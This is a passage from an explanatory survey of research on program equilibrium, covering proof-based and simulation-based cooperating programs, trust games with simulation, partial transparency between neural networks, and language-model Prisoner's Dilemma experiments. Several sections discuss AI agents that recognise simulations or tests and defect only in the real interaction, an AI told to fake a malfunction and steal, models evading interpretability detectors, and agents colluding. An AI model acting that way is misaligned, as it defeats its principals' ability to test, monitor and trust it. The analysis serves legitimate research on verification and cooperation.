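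Duclaux and colleagues removed the obstacle by building a proof system in which the exchange is exact. They added two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without settling which. They measured the length of a proof by counting its symbols, with every symbol counted equally. Exchanging the two action symbols throughout a proof therefore gives a valid proof of the mirror-image statement, with the same length. Statements also have to refer to programs, and a program's code number would stay the same under the exchange. The researchers therefore gave programs names that contain the action symbols, so that exchanging the symbols turns the name of DUPOC into the name of CUPOD.

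The result then takes three steps.

1. Exchanging the actions in both programs of any match exchanges both of the actions they take, because each proof search succeeds exactly when its mirror image does.
2. In the match between DUPOC and CUPOD, the exchange turns DUPOC into CUPOD and CUPOD into DUPOC. This is the same match with the seats swapped. So whatever DUPOC does in it, CUPOD must do the opposite.
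3. Either DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects, or the reverse. Soundness rules out the first.

DUPOC therefore defects and CUPOD cooperates, at every *k*. In the file-swapping example, DUPOC's principal gets 1.5 and CUPOD's loses 0.5. Although CUPOD cooperates, DUPOC finds no proof of this within its limit. CUPOD cooperates only because its own search fails, and proving that a search fails can be much harder than proving that it succeeds.

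This match bears most directly on who benefits from transparency, because both programs see everything about each other and one still exploits the other. The default action each program takes when it cannot prove anything determines the outcome. The theorem holds for the paper's own proof system, and a system that treated the two actions unevenly could in principle give a different result.

### What the computer check adds

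Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program, the kernel, verifies every step of a mathematical proof. The formalization has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. The researchers wrote the definitions and planned the structure, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. The kernel rejects an invalid step whoever wrote it. To trust the results, a reader must check the ten definitions they rest on and trust the existing logic library that the proofs use. The check is worth having because experts easily make mistakes when they reason about these programs by hand, but it can't establish that the definitions are a good model of real agents.

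The analysis covers all 78 pairings among twelve programs, including each program's match with itself, and settles 69 of them. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem in logic. In one, DUPOC faces a program that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD, which it recognizes by searching for a proof that the opponent's code is CUPOD's. Against DUPOC this search fails, so the program cooperates. To cooperate in return, DUPOC must prove within *k* characters that a search of *k* characters fails. Nobody knows whether that is possible. The answer depends on how long a proof system needs to prove that it contains no short contradiction. If the proof fits within *k* characters, both programs cooperate; if it doesn't, DUPOC exploits the other.

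### Do different designs cooperate with each other?

Agents built by different people would probably not use the same design, so a design that works only with agents of the same design would be of little use. Oesterheld worked out on paper how four programs would act against one another. Three are proof-based: DUPOC, CIMCIC, and Bárász and colleagues' PrudentBot. The fourth cooperates with a small probability and otherwise runs its opponent's code and copies the result.

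DUPOC cooperates with a program that always cooperates and gets a payoff of 1, when it could have got 1.5 by defecting. PrudentBot defects against such a program, because it cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

Oesterheld proves that all four cooperate with one another and that every pairing is an equilibrium. Against DUPOC, the copying program either cooperates outright, with small probability, or does what DUPOC does. A proof that the copying program cooperates would make DUPOC cooperate, and the copying program would then cooperate too. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, so both cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates with the copying program only if PrudentBot is designed to tolerate the copying program's small chance of cooperating with a program that always defects.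 The program that cooperates only with copies of itself cooperates with none of the four.

For these results, Oesterheld sets aside the limit on proof length, but notes that such details matter more for PrudentBot than for the others. PrudentBot's second condition requires a proof that a proof-seeking opponent would find nothing, which is again the problem of proving that a search fails. Bárász and colleagues dealt with this by letting PrudentBot check that condition in a stronger proof system. Duclaux and colleagues built a limited PrudentBot with a single system, and found that its matches with DUPOC, CIMCIC and a copy of itself each end in either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and that which of the two depends on the unsolved problem. Critch and colleagues' result that DUPOC and CIMCIC cooperate with each other does hold for proofs of limited length.

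The Prisoner's Dilemma is also a favorable test because all four programs aim for the same outcome. In a game with several good outcomes that favor different players, two equally robust programs could require different ones, as the lopsided and even texts did above.

### Would players end up cooperating?

Since mutual defection is still an equilibrium, players may not reach the cooperative one. Duclaux and colleagues studied this using a set of eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. Their payoffs are exactly double those used here. Some of the equilibria produce full cooperation, one produces mutual cooperation 11 times in 18, and the rest produce mutual defection. DUPOC is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

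They then simulated populations in which programs meet at random and those that earn more than the average become more common. Every population that started from a random mixture ended in full cooperation. Often DUPOC survived alongside the unconditional cooperators. This state is not secure, because defectors can invade a population of only unconditional cooperators, whereas no program in the set earns more against a population of DUPOCs than DUPOC itself. With larger sets of programs, the rate of full cooperation was at least 97.5 per cent. When they assumed the opposite answer to the unsolved problem, the rate for the original set was 95.9 per cent.

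This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the programs, and the simulations ignored the computation needed to find proofs. A program that searches through every text of up to *k* characters takes time that grows exponentially with *k*. Critch and colleagues reply that Löb's theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, and that if both programs happen to try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that two DUPOCs with a cleverer search could cooperate on an ordinary computer, and they pose building such a pair as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues judged the search impractical and, rather than running the programs, proved what they do.

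Agents can also cooperate without being certain that the other will. Critch and colleagues describe a variant of DUPOC that cooperates with probability *q* if it proves that the opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. Two copies of this variant both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 0.9 when *q* is 0.95.

The larger obstacle is that people now want agents to be much more complex than the programs in these proofs. DUPOC and its relatives can be proved to behave as described because they are a few lines long and were designed to be easy to reason about. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, so they use programs that run the opponent's code instead of proving theorems about it.

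## Agents that simulate each other

An agent that has another agent's code can run it and see what it does, without proving anything about it. Extra comments in the code don't change the result. Cooper and colleagues consider simulation more practical than proof.

The simplest program that simulates its opponent runs the opponent's code to predict how the opponent will act against it, then copies that action. If A submits this program and B then chooses a program in response, B does best to submit one that cooperates. If both players submit it, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on forever, so neither program ever acts.

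### Ending the loop at random

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, ends the loop by having the program sometimes cooperate without looking at its opponent:

```
given the opponent's source code:
    with probability ε:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run the opponent's code against this program
        do whatever the opponent did
```

This is the copying program that also cooperates with DUPOC, CIMCIC and PrudentBot.

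Suppose both players submit it with ε = 0.1. Each run has a one-in-ten chance of ending the chain, so A's program starts (1 − ε)/ε = 9 nested runs on average. The chance of 50 or more nested runs is about 0.5%, and the chance that the chain never ends is zero. The last run cooperates outright, the run above it copies that move, and so on up the chain, so A's program always cooperates. B's program does the same through its own chain, and each player gets 1.

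Against a program that always defects, the copying program cooperates one time in ten and otherwise copies the defection. It loses 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 on average, while DUPOC would lose nothing. A smaller ε reduces the loss but requires more nested runs when two copying programs meet. With ε = 0.01, the average loss is 0.005 and two such programs need 99 nested runs on average.

To see when the pair is in equilibrium, suppose B switches to a program that cooperates with probability *p* against A's. A's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*, and B's average payoff is

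1.5[ε + (1 − ε)*p*] − 0.5*p* = 1.5ε + (1 − 1.5ε)*p*.

When ε is below 2/3, B's expected payoff rises with *p*, so B does best by always cooperating, which yields 1. When ε is above 2/3, A's program cooperates so often regardless of what B does that B does better by defecting. The players can choose different values of ε, and Oesterheld notes that one can even set it to 0, since the other's program will end the chain of simulations.

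The copying program resembles tit-for-tat, and its blind cooperation corresponds to tit-for-tat's cooperative first move. Oesterheld shows that the same method turns any repeated-game strategy that depends only on the opponent's last move into a program that is exactly as exploitable as the strategy.

Long chains waste computation, since two copying programs always end up cooperating. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld suggested that a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, might recognise this pattern. It could then draw the length of the chain at random and work out the result without running the chain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could return "cooperate" at once. This saves computation only against code that the compiler recognises.

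Like DUPOC, the copying program cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it could exploit them. To exploit an opponent, it would have to find out whether the opponent would still cooperate if the copying program defected. That is hard to simulate, because the opponent reads the copying program's code and it is unclear what code a defecting version should have.

Oesterheld is not sure that exploiting unconditional cooperators is wise, because they may be bait. Suppose B flips a coin to choose between a program that always cooperates and one that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first. A program that exploits the first gets 1.5 from it and 0 from the other, or 0.75 on average, while a program that cooperates with both gets 1. The argument is strongest when a skilled opponent wrote the code. In a tournament full of careless entries, Oesterheld would mostly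 try to exploit the unconditional cooperators.

### Three or more players

With three players, each program has to simulate two others. At ε = 0.1, each run starts an average of 1.8 new runs, which leads to an average of about 357 runs at the tenth level. The whole process finishes only one time in nine. It is certain to finish only if ε is at least one-half, and then each program acts without simulating the others at least half the time.

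A program could simulate just one opponent, chosen at random, but it might then punish the wrong player. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which player 1 can fine either player 2 or player 3 for defecting. If player 1's program simulates player 2 and sees a defection, it can't tell whether player 2 cheated or was punishing player 3 for cheating.

Their solution gives every program the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below ε, each program acts at once. Otherwise it runs every player's program, including its own, on shortened copies of the list, with the first number removed, then the first two, and so on until a number below ε is at the front.

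Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. Each program first runs all the programs on the list starting at 0.04, where they act immediately, and then on the list starting at 0.35, where they can see what happened at 0.04 before acting. It then makes its real move. This is like a three-round game in which each player remembers the earlier rounds. Only the last round counts, but no program can tell which round that is, because a list doesn't show whether numbers have been removed from its front.

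The programs can now respond to a whole history, for example by cooperating until someone defects and defecting from then on. The two-player copying program can't do this, because it has access to only one earlier move. Many of the simulations still repeat one another, but if the programs store and reuse each result, the expected running time is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε.

Cooper and colleagues prove that if the programs share a list of random numbers, simulation can sustain every feasible outcome that gives each player more than its minimax payoff. This is nearly everything that programs can sustain by comparing their texts, and it includes outcomes that require the players to coordinate their random choices. The proof relies on programs that punish anyone who uses private random numbers. Oesterheld gives an example where this is awkward, in which a player has to choose a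 password but everyone can work out any password chosen with the shared numbers.

### Without shared random numbers

If each program has only its own random numbers, some of these outcomes become impossible. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate can instead defect and try to run off with the gold. If one or two pirates defect, they get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. If all three defect, the two lowest-numbered pirates get 14 each and the third gets nothing. If two pirates each hire a lawyer, all three pirates get 9 whatever the third one does, but a single lawyer can't stop a defector.

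Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, and the other two simulate it, each using its own random numbers. Pirate 1 can arrange for the defection to turn up either in all of a given pirate's simulations or in none of them. Each of the others then independently catches it with probability 3/4, so both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 averages 10.75, or about 10.66 if the others respond by defecting instead of hiring lawyers. Both are more than the 10 it would get by cooperating, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium. With a shared list of random numbers, the other two would see the same result and could hire lawyers together.

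The difficulty disappears when each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action, because each punishment then works whether or not anyone else punishes. The Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here is such a game. For games in general, Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation-based programs without shared random numbers cannot sustain every outcome that text-comparing programs can. Which outcomes these simulation-based programs can sustain is an open question.

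Sharing random numbers also requires the players to agree on a scheme in advance. Oesterheld told Filan that if the players choose slightly different values of ε, the programs still finish, but the match with a repeated game breaks down. If the players draw on different public sources, they have no shared numbers. Programs that compare texts also need prior agreement, but on a whole program, which is much more to agree on than a scheme for sharing random numbers. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a joint simulation device that lets the players watch the same simulation of their encounter before they act. Cooper and colleagues describe their method as a decentralised version of this device.

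### Paying to simulate one side

Often only one side can simulate the other, and the simulation costs money. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, imagine that Alice has $100,000 in savings and could entrust it to an AI made by a company called Bobble. An honest AI would earn $50,000, which Alice and Bobble would split evenly. But Bobble could instruct the AI to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. The payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first, are:

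| | AI is honest | AI steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Alice walks away and both get nothing. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, only one player can cheat, so only Alice needs evidence.

Suppose Bobble shares enough of its code that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate it. If Bobble were always honest, Alice would save the fee and trust blindly, but if Alice always trusted blindly, Bobble would steal. In equilibrium both therefore randomise. Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly. Stealing succeeds one time in six, so it is worth $150,000/6 = $25,000 to Bobble on average, the same as honesty. Bobble steals 7 per cent of the time, so trusting blindly costs Alice 0.07 × $100,000 = $7,000 on average, equal to the fee. Alice ends up with $16,250 on average and Bobble with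 $25,000. In a little over 1 per cent of cases, Alice trusts blindly and Bobble steals.

If the fee falls, Alice still simulates Bobble five times in six, because that rate leaves Bobble indifferent between stealing and not stealing. Bobble steals less often, though, only 1 per cent of the time when the fee is $1,000. If the fee is above $20,000, simulating is no longer worth it for Alice, and she walks away.

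At any positive fee there is also an equilibrium in which Bobble usually steals and Alice walks away without checking. Simulation therefore makes the better outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. Kovařík and colleagues extend the result to a broad class of games in which both players would gain if the simulated player could credibly commit to one action. They assume the simulator always responds in its own best interest, so their results don't cover players who would accept a loss to punish the other player.

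Bobble might want to pay the simulation fee itself. If it paid Alice more than the fee, she would always simulate it, and it would have to be honest. But in a later paper, some of the same researchers doubt that this would work in practice, because Alice could keep the money and check carelessly.

### When the option to simulate does harm

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator benefits. Oesterheld, speaking to Filan, made a similar point about financial trading, where firms have good reason to hide how their programs work.

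The simulator can also be the one who loses. In this game from Kovařík and colleagues, A can simulate B:

| | B plays left | B plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, B plays left, which is better for B whatever A does. A responds with down, so A gets 2 and B gets 1. If A can simulate B, then B can influence A's move by choosing its own. When A simulates and sees left, it plays down and B gets 1. When it sees right, it plays up and B gets 2. With a fee of 0.1 for simulating, there is an equilibrium in which A simulates half the time and otherwise plays up, while B plays right 95 per cent of the time. A then gets 0.95 on average and B gets 2. Down and left is still an equilibrium, but A would be safer without the option to simulate.

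Simulation can hurt both players when cooperation depends on the simulated player keeping a secret. Suppose B can store data with A under one of a hundred passwords, or stay away, which gives both of them 0. If B stores the data and A leaves it alone, each gains 1. If A guesses the password and breaks in, A gains 3 and B loses 5, but a wrong guess gets A nothing. Guessing is worth only 0.03 to A on average, so A leaves the data alone and B stores it. If A could learn the password by simulating B, A would break in, so B would stay away and both would get 0.

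Now suppose A can give up 0.1 of its payoff to simulate B and learn the password. Breaking in then gives A 2 more than leaving the data alone, so A will simulate unless B very rarely stores data. In equilibrium, B stores its data 5 per cent of the time and A simulates one time in six. A's average payoff falls from 1 to 0.05 and B's from 1 to 0. A would therefore prefer to lose the ability to simulate B, and B would accept some loss of payoff to make itself impossible to simulate.

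Lowering the fee for simulation doesn't always improve the outcome either. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game in which the best outcome requires a fee that is neither zero nor prohibitive.

### Opponents that randomise

In these examples, the simulation shows exactly what the other agent will do. If that agent uses random numbers that the simulator can't predict, the simulator learns only the odds of each action. For example, it learns nothing useful by simulating a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that this kind of randomness removes the benefit of simulation in the simple trust game.

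In their version, Bob's robot asks Alice for $100,000. If the robot is honest, each of them gains $20,000. If it steals, Bob gains $100,000 and Alice loses the same amount. Simulating the robot costs Alice $2,000. Suppose Bob plans to submit a robot that is always honest. He could instead submit one that steals 1 per cent of the time, and an Alice who simulated it would still trust it. Having already paid the fee, she would trust any robot that is honest more than 100/120 of the time, or about 83.3 per cent. Bob therefore has no reason to submit a robot more honest than that. But Alice gains nothing on average from trusting such a robot, so she can't recover the $2,000. She therefore doesn't simulate, and without simulating she walks away.

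The benefit returns if Alice can also trust the robot partially, in a way the robot can't detect. Suppose partial trust gives Alice and Bob $10,000 each if the robot is honest, but costs Alice $25,000 and gives Bob $25,000 if it steals. After simulating the robot, Alice will now trust it fully only if it is honest at least 75/85 of the time, about 88.2 per cent. Bob wants her full trust, so he makes the robot honest exactly that often. At that rate, full trust is worth about $5,900 to Alice, more than the fee.

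With these numbers, Bob still submits an always-stealing robot 8 per cent of the time, because Alice does not always check. Alice simulates about 31 per cent of the time and otherwise trusts partially without checking. On average, she ends up with about $3,400 and Bob with about $17,200.

Such options do not help if the robot sees Alice's move before it acts. Kovařík and colleagues prove that learning only the odds never helps in games of that kind. They also prove that deciding whether simulation would help in an arbitrary game is NP-hard, so they look for classes of games where its effect is clear. One such class is games that depend on privacy. In the password example, A would learn only that B picks a password at random, so B could safely store its data.

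This matters for agents built on language models, which usually choose their words partly at random. Running such an agent many times shows how often it cheats, but not whether it will cheat this time. To gain more trust, its owner could fix the agent's random numbers in advance and let the other side simulate it with the same numbers, provided the other side could check that the agent later used them.

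### When the copy recognises the test

The 2023 results also assume that the AI can't tell whether it is in a simulation, or can't act on the difference. The rules of program games ensure this, because a program receives only code and random numbers, both in a simulation and in the real game. A deployed agent receives much more, such as the date, its account balance and replies from other companies' systems. If a copy running on Alice's computer lacks any of these, or receives an unconvincing imitation, the agent could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real interaction.

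The copying program would see such an agent cooperate in its simulations, so it would cooperate and get −0.5 every time. When ε is 0.1, this loss is ten times its average loss against a program that openly defects.

In the trust game, cooperation can fail even if an AI only occasionally recognises that it is being simulated. Suppose a Bobble AI with instructions to steal recognises a simulation with probability *r* and behaves honestly when it does. Even if Alice simulates every time, stealing succeeds with probability *r* and is worth 150*r* to Bobble on average, while honesty is worth 25. Once *r* exceeds one-sixth, Bobble does better by stealing however often Alice simulates, so Alice walks away, as she would without a simulator.

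When *r* is 0.1, cooperation is still possible, but Alice has to simulate about 93 per cent of the time and Bobble steals 7.8 per cent of the time. The highest recognition rate Alice can tolerate falls as the stakes rise. If theft were worth $2.5 million to Bobble and honesty still $25,000, that limit would be 1 per cent.

Simulating the AI several times helps only if each run has an independent chance of fooling it. If the AI recognised each run independently with probability one-half, it would recognise, and so pass, all three of three runs only one time in eight, which is below the limit of one-sixth. But if it recognises simulations by something missing from every run, passing a hundred runs is no stronger evidence than passing one.

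Simulation therefore shows how an agent will act only if the simulated code is the code that will run and the agent can't distinguish the simulated inputs from the real ones. Two principals could try to meet the second condition by running the tests and the real interaction in the same closed environment and letting in nothing that differs between the two. This suits a single sealed choice like the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not an agent that books travel and has to look up today's prices and make a real payment. For that kind of work, a program that checks each payment before it goes through has an advantage over simulation because it still works if the agent knows that the payment is real.

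## Partial transparency between trained models

A trained neural network is also a program, so its owner could enter it in a program game by handing over its weights. DUPOC and the other programs in the last two sections can cooperate because the code they receive gives them useful information. But a large network's weights are billions of numbers produced by training, and nobody can yet tell from the numbers alone what the model will do in a given situation.

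Two networks could still compare weights and cooperate if the weights match, like the program that cooperates only with a copy of itself. But training either network further would break the match and end the cooperation, and networks with the same weights can still behave differently. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) points out that two agents built on language models are exact copies only if they also share the software around the model and the instructions in the prompt. Agents that serve different principals will usually have different instructions.

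### Why networks can't yet read each other

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, explain that it is hard to train networks to read each other's weights because at least one of them has to take in an input at least as large as itself. Most successful models are orders of magnitude larger than their inputs, and the researchers knew of no project that had trained general-purpose networks to play under full transparency. Simpler cases are difficult too. In experiments that Hutter published in 2020, the players used the copying program from the last section with only a few numbers left to learn. They did not reach cooperation when each simply trained to do well against the other, but they did with training methods that take into account how the other player will learn.

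Interpretability researchers study a network's weights and internal activity to work out how it produces its outputs. A reliable method would let one agent, or an auditor that both sides trust, check directly what another agent is going to do. In recent work on games between AI agents, such a method is still a hope for the future. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) contrasts program code, which people can inspect and test, with "opaque neural weights". Duclaux and colleagues expect interpretability to help identify the parts of a model's computation that other agents could use to predict its actions, but they don't attempt this themselves. Sharing weights also makes a model's weaknesses easier to find and attack.

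### One number instead of the code

Oesterheld and colleagues therefore ask how little the agents need to see of each other to cooperate. Each principal submits a policy, which receives a single number before acting. The number measures, possibly with random error, how much the two policies differ. A mediator who wants to encourage cooperation might supply it, or the agents might learn that they are similar by seeing that their policies came from the same code base.

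The simplest policies cooperate if the number they see is at or below some threshold and defect otherwise. Suppose each policy sees the distance between A's threshold and B's, plus its own random error, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. If both players choose a threshold of 1, the number never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate and each gets a payoff of 1.

Now suppose B lowers its threshold to 0.8 so that it defects occasionally. The distance becomes 0.2, so A's policy cooperates only when its error is at most 0.8, which happens 80 per cent of the time. B's policy cooperates 60 per cent of the time. B's average payoff falls to 1.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, because a policy that defects more often also looks less like A's.

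Any other threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium if both players choose it. Two policies with a threshold of 0.3 cooperate 30 per cent of the time, and neither player gains by moving alone. If both thresholds are 0 or lower, both players always defect. The kind of error matters too. If it follows a bell curve and cooperating gives the other player only twice what it costs, the players cooperate at most half the time in equilibrium. (In the payoffs used here, the benefit is three times the cost.)

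In principle, showing agents a single number can support every equilibrium outcome that showing them each other's full source code can. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any outcome that gives each player at least its minimax payoff, some measure of the difference between the players' policies makes it an equilibrium, even if the measure can only be 0 or 1. The players settle on a pair of policies. The measure is 0 if both have submitted them and 1 if either has switched, and each policy responds to a 1 by holding the other player to its minimax payoff. The agents don't need to read each other's policies, but they need to trust whoever computes the measure, who has to examine both policies closely enough to notice any switch.

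More natural measures of difference can lead to fairer outcomes than comparing source code. Programs that compare texts can sustain a deal that gives one player 1.3 and the other 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that both players get the same payoff in an equilibrium if no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for the other. This holds in symmetric games where each player's action adds a separate amount to each payoff, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The measure must treat the players alike, be lowest for copies, and allow a player to look as different as possible whatever action it takes. Under these conditions, the player who gets less from an unequal deal could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

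### Training networks to use the number

To test whether networks can learn such policies, Oesterheld and colleagues built a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating and defecting each require a network to learn a complicated function. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate fully and −5 if both defect. The networks received a noisy measure of how much their outputs differed. The two networks took turns training, each improving its own payoff against the current version of the other.

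The 26 runs that started from random networks generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of about −5.26. Cooperating with similar opponents helps a network only if its opponent already does the same, and two random networks almost never do. The researchers therefore pretrained each network to do well both against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. The networks learned to cooperate when the number was low and to move towards defection as it rose. After pretraining, 26 of 28 runs settled into partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77, a little closer to full cooperation than to defection, and the two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average.

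So this kind of cooperation can survive selfish training, but selfish training doesn't produce it on its own. Even the pretrained networks, which cooperated almost fully at first, quickly became less cooperative when they trained against each other. Random networks are also poor substitutes for real opponents, because a network that has only learned to tell copies from random policies may still cooperate with a quite different opponent.

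### Changes that the other side can't see

Duclaux and colleagues prove that partial transparency adds no pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes to those of the ordinary game if both players have undetectable deviations, meaning each could change its program's action without changing what the other side sees.

Suppose there were an equilibrium in which both players cooperate. A could switch to a program that defects but looks the same to B's program. B's program would receive the same input and so would still cooperate, and A would get 1.5 instead of 1. The original pair of programs was therefore not an equilibrium.

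In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect even if only one of them has this freedom. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the player with this freedom must be playing its best response to the other's action, which here is to defect. The other player then defects too, as it does when only one program can read the other's code.

Black-box testing, where one side sees only a model's answers, illustrates the theorem. A model that can tell test requests from the real one can pass a thousand tests and then defect. Suppose instead that B sends A's model a single test request that the model can't distinguish from the real one, and then copies its choice. If the model defects with probability *q* on any request, B also defects with probability *q*, and A gets 1.5(1 − *q*) − 0.5(1 − *q*) = 1 − *q* on average. A therefore does best if its model never defects.

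Interpretability would have to meet the same condition. Suppose researchers found a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever a model is about to defect. The pattern would give B useful evidence only if A couldn't train a model that defects without showing it. If a method has worked only on models that weren't trained to evade it, we don't yet know whether it meets this condition.

### How much transparency is enough

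Programs written for full transparency need a rule for acting on uncertain beliefs. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments, a program works out which of its possible opponents it would cooperate with and adds up their probabilities. It cooperates if the total reaches a threshold, which the researchers call its caution. Suppose a version of DUPOC receives the belief that its opponent is another DUPOC with probability 0.7 and an unconditional defector with probability 0.3. With a caution of 0.6 it cooperates, and with a caution of 0.8 it defects. The less cautious version can be exploited, because the opponent may be the defector.

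The experiments used the eight programs from the researchers' study of full transparency. Each program received a blurred signal of its opponent's identity, and the researchers tested two kinds of signal. One made programs harder to tell apart the more often they acted alike, and the other made them harder to tell apart the more similar their code was. The researchers measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 (no information) to 1 (certainty). They varied it in steps of 0.01 and tried nine levels of caution. At each setting they calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread.

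Full cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for signals about conduct and 0.07 for signals about code. The threshold rose with each further increase in caution, and programs that required certainty needed full transparency. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency where they cycled without settling.

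More transparency meant more cooperation in this experiment, and a fairly small amount was enough for programs willing to take some risk. Where the agents are supposed to check each other, the same cooperation would be collusion. But the players could choose only from eight fixed programs, so nobody could write a new one that looked like DUPOC through the blurred signal and then defected, as a real opponent would try to do. The single threshold also depends on an assumption about the unsolved logic problem that affected the full-transparency results. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but without a single clean threshold. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency always allows at least as much cooperation in other games.

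### Language models with a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues tested similarity scores on nine language models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT 5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B and the older GPT-4o. Each model played a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma and was told to maximise its points. The prompt stated, as a percentage, how similar the other agent's decision-making was to the model's own. They collected ten answers at each level from 0 to 100 per cent.

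Without a score, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, six of the nine models never cooperated when it was 0 per cent, reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70 per cent when the score was 80 per cent, and it stopped cooperating at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

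The models' written reasoning suggests that many of them treated the score as the probability that the other agent would make the same choice. In this version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who cooperates alone gets 0. If the other agent matches a cooperative choice with probability *b* and otherwise defects, cooperating gives 2*b* points on average and defecting gives 1, so cooperating is better when *b* is above one-half. Adding 3 points for having a cooperative partner lowers that threshold to one-fifth. When the researchers made this change, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma switched to cooperating at lower scores.

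This cooperation differs from the kind Oesterheld and colleagues studied. In their setting, a principal that submits a less cooperative policy changes the number its opponent sees, and the opponent responds. In this experiment, the score is fixed before the models choose, so a model that sees 90 per cent loses nothing by defecting. Each player can therefore deviate undetected, and standard game theory predicts defection at every score. The models that cooperated did so because they treated their own choice as evidence about the other's, which philosophers call evidential decision theory. Critics reply that a choice can't influence another agent that decides separately, and GPT 5.4 mini reasoned the same way. Kundu and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which more capable models leaned further towards the evidential view. A principal still has no guarantee that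 the agent it meets reasons this way.

The models also did not check whether the score meant anything. The researchers told them that it came from one of ten tests, ranging from moral dilemmas to strings of random coin tosses, and the choice of test made little difference. Of the five models, only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that agreement on coin tosses or die rolls is noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. An opponent could exploit such models by inventing a score.

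Letting the models judge similarity themselves didn't solve this. Five models read each other's answers and explanations on several tests and then estimated how similar they were. On a set of very hard exam questions, their answers agreed so seldom that they defected almost every time when using the measured similarity score, and averaged 1.02 points. When they used their own estimates, they averaged 1.62. Seeing explanations as well as answers generally raised the estimates. The extra information led to more cooperation here, even though the models hadn't learned from it that their partners were more alike than the answers indicated.

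Some models also cooperated less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* cites this sensitivity to wording as one reason simple games with current models are weak evidence about advanced agents. The games are also famous enough to appear in training data, and models may recognise that they are being tested. Current models often pursue goals inconsistently, so what looks like cooperation may just be poor strategy.

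### Language models that write readable programs

A language model can avoid the problem of unreadable weights by writing a short program to make its choice, so that the other side has to understand only the program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models could understand such programs. They collected 239 human-written strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, had an accuracy of 87.6 per cent, which fell to 84.2 per cent after the researchers removed the comments and replaced every meaningful name with a random string.

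That is good evidence that models can follow the logic of strategic code without relying on labels. But a real opponent would look for programs that the model misjudges, so an error rate of about one in eight could still be harmful. The models also did worse on programs that use random numbers, and the test covered only one very simple opponent.

Next, agents built on the open-weight model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each program received its opponent's code when it ran. The agents played ten matches of ten rounds each, and after each match they could study the programs that had just played and write new ones. Some agents were told only to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. They played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting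 coins. Each player in the Coin Game has a color and loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of that color.

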